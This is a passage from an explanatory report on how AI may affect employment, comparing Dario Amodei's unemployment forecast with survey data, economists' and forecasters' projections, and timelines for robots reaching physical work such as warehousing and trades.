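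Workers move between cognitive and other occupations fairly often, even in normal times. In American survey data from 2010 to 2019, 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work found it in another kind of occupation. The share was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals. Among unemployed people from other occupations who found work, 11% moved into cognitive ones. Competition would therefore probably increase first in jobs that need little training, such as delivery, warehousing and food service. In the substantial scenario, at today's level of employment, the economy would have about 4 million fewer cognitive jobs and 2.9 million more jobs of other kinds.

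There is little direct evidence that office workers are moving into skilled trades. The National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks American enrolment, reported that enrolment at community colleges with a strong vocational focus rose about 16% in 2023. But this rise came before capable AI agents and followed a pandemic slump, and these colleges also teach office subjects. Young people's employment has grown in occupations with little exposure to AI, but those occupations include cleaning and warehouse labour as well as plumbing.

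Training also delays competition for jobs in the trades. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who leaves an office job to start one in 2027 would not qualify before 2031. Office workers who lose their jobs could lower pay for warehouse staff well before they affect electricians' pay.

### Forecasts with dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a May 2025 interview with Axios that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The first of those years ended in May 2026, and US unemployment was 4.0% that November. For the rate to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 250,000 a month.

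Losing half of entry-level office jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to Amodei's range. In the ADP records, workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations made up about 4% of employment in November 2022. If half of them became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about two percentage points. It would reach Amodei's range only if many experienced workers also lost their jobs, or if "entry-level" covered far more workers than this group.

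*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei's position has since changed more than once. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and produce far more. In June he again warned of lasting job losses. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

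McCrory's forecast is compatible with a large effect by 2030. The three scenarios, which he co-wrote, hardly diverge before the end of 2027. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) likewise reports that its panel of forecasters expected unemployment of only about 4.4% in June 2027. Amodei's range begins near the extreme scenario's 11.9% unemployment, so it requires AI to take over work about as fast as in that scenario.

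For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5% by 2030 and only a small decline in the share of adults working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. The survey ended in February 2026, before much of that year's growth in the use of AI agents.

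The economists expected this participation rate to fall from 62.6% to 58.3% by 2050, according to Morningstar. If AI progressed rapidly, their median forecast was 55.0%, with a range from 45.5% to 61.0%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The 3.3-point difference between these forecasts equals about 9 million people at today's adult population. This difference is not comparable with Amodei's unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

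Even with rapid AI progress, these economists expected labour productivity to grow by only 3.2% a year in 2030. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4%. The economists' rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, so they presumably doubt that such abilities would change production quickly. Forecasters on Metaculus give median forecasts for the change in American employment of +1% in 2027, −0.5% in 2030 and −4% in 2035.

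Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, but the extreme scenario also shows little change by then, so that outcome would fit both views. If AI's share of work grew faster and employment then fell in the same occupations, that would be stronger evidence against their view than another capable model would be.

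The Carnegie Endowment traces such disagreements to different views on when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs will appear. It places Amodei and Korinek among those who expect capable AI within five to ten years and few new jobs. The speed of adoption also matters, since an employer can have access to a reliable AI agent for years before reorganising work around it.

### How long physical work could lag

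Forecasts from people who build or study robots mostly imply a long delay before effects on jobs in physical work. The International Federation of Robotics expects no acceleration in robot installations through 2029, and Brooks expects no profitable, dexterous humanoids before 2035. Both forecasts largely extrapolate from the kind of progress robotics has made so far.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that this progress could speed up sharply once AI can do most cognitive work. AI would design better robots and direct people in building them, and the robots would then help build more robots and factories. If this worked, the shortage of engineers would ease at the same time as the cost of machines fell.

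Mass production can expand quickly. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year. Humanoid makers will probably ship about 50,000 robots in 2026. The table shows when their total shipments would pass 10 million, about a sixth of the number of American jobs outside the cognitive occupations.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Total passes 10 million |
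| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2037 |
| 100% | 2033 |
| 200% | 2031 |

These are the earliest dates to expect an effect of that size. They are calculated as if no robot wears out and every robot does useful work full-time, which most of today's humanoids do not. The robots would also be spread around the world. The wartime government bought every aircraft it could get, while robot makers still struggle to find enough worthwhile uses for their machines.

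The main uncertainty is how much AI can speed up engineering that depends on physical tests. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and its benefits accumulate slowly. They think this is likely a lower bound, because they leave out some ways research and automation could reinforce each other. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

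Once robots can do a job cheaply, employment could fall faster than in offices, especially in warehouses, where staff turnover is high. Skilled trades would probably take longer, because the work varies more between sites and many tradespeople work for small firms that would not have enough work for an expensive robot.
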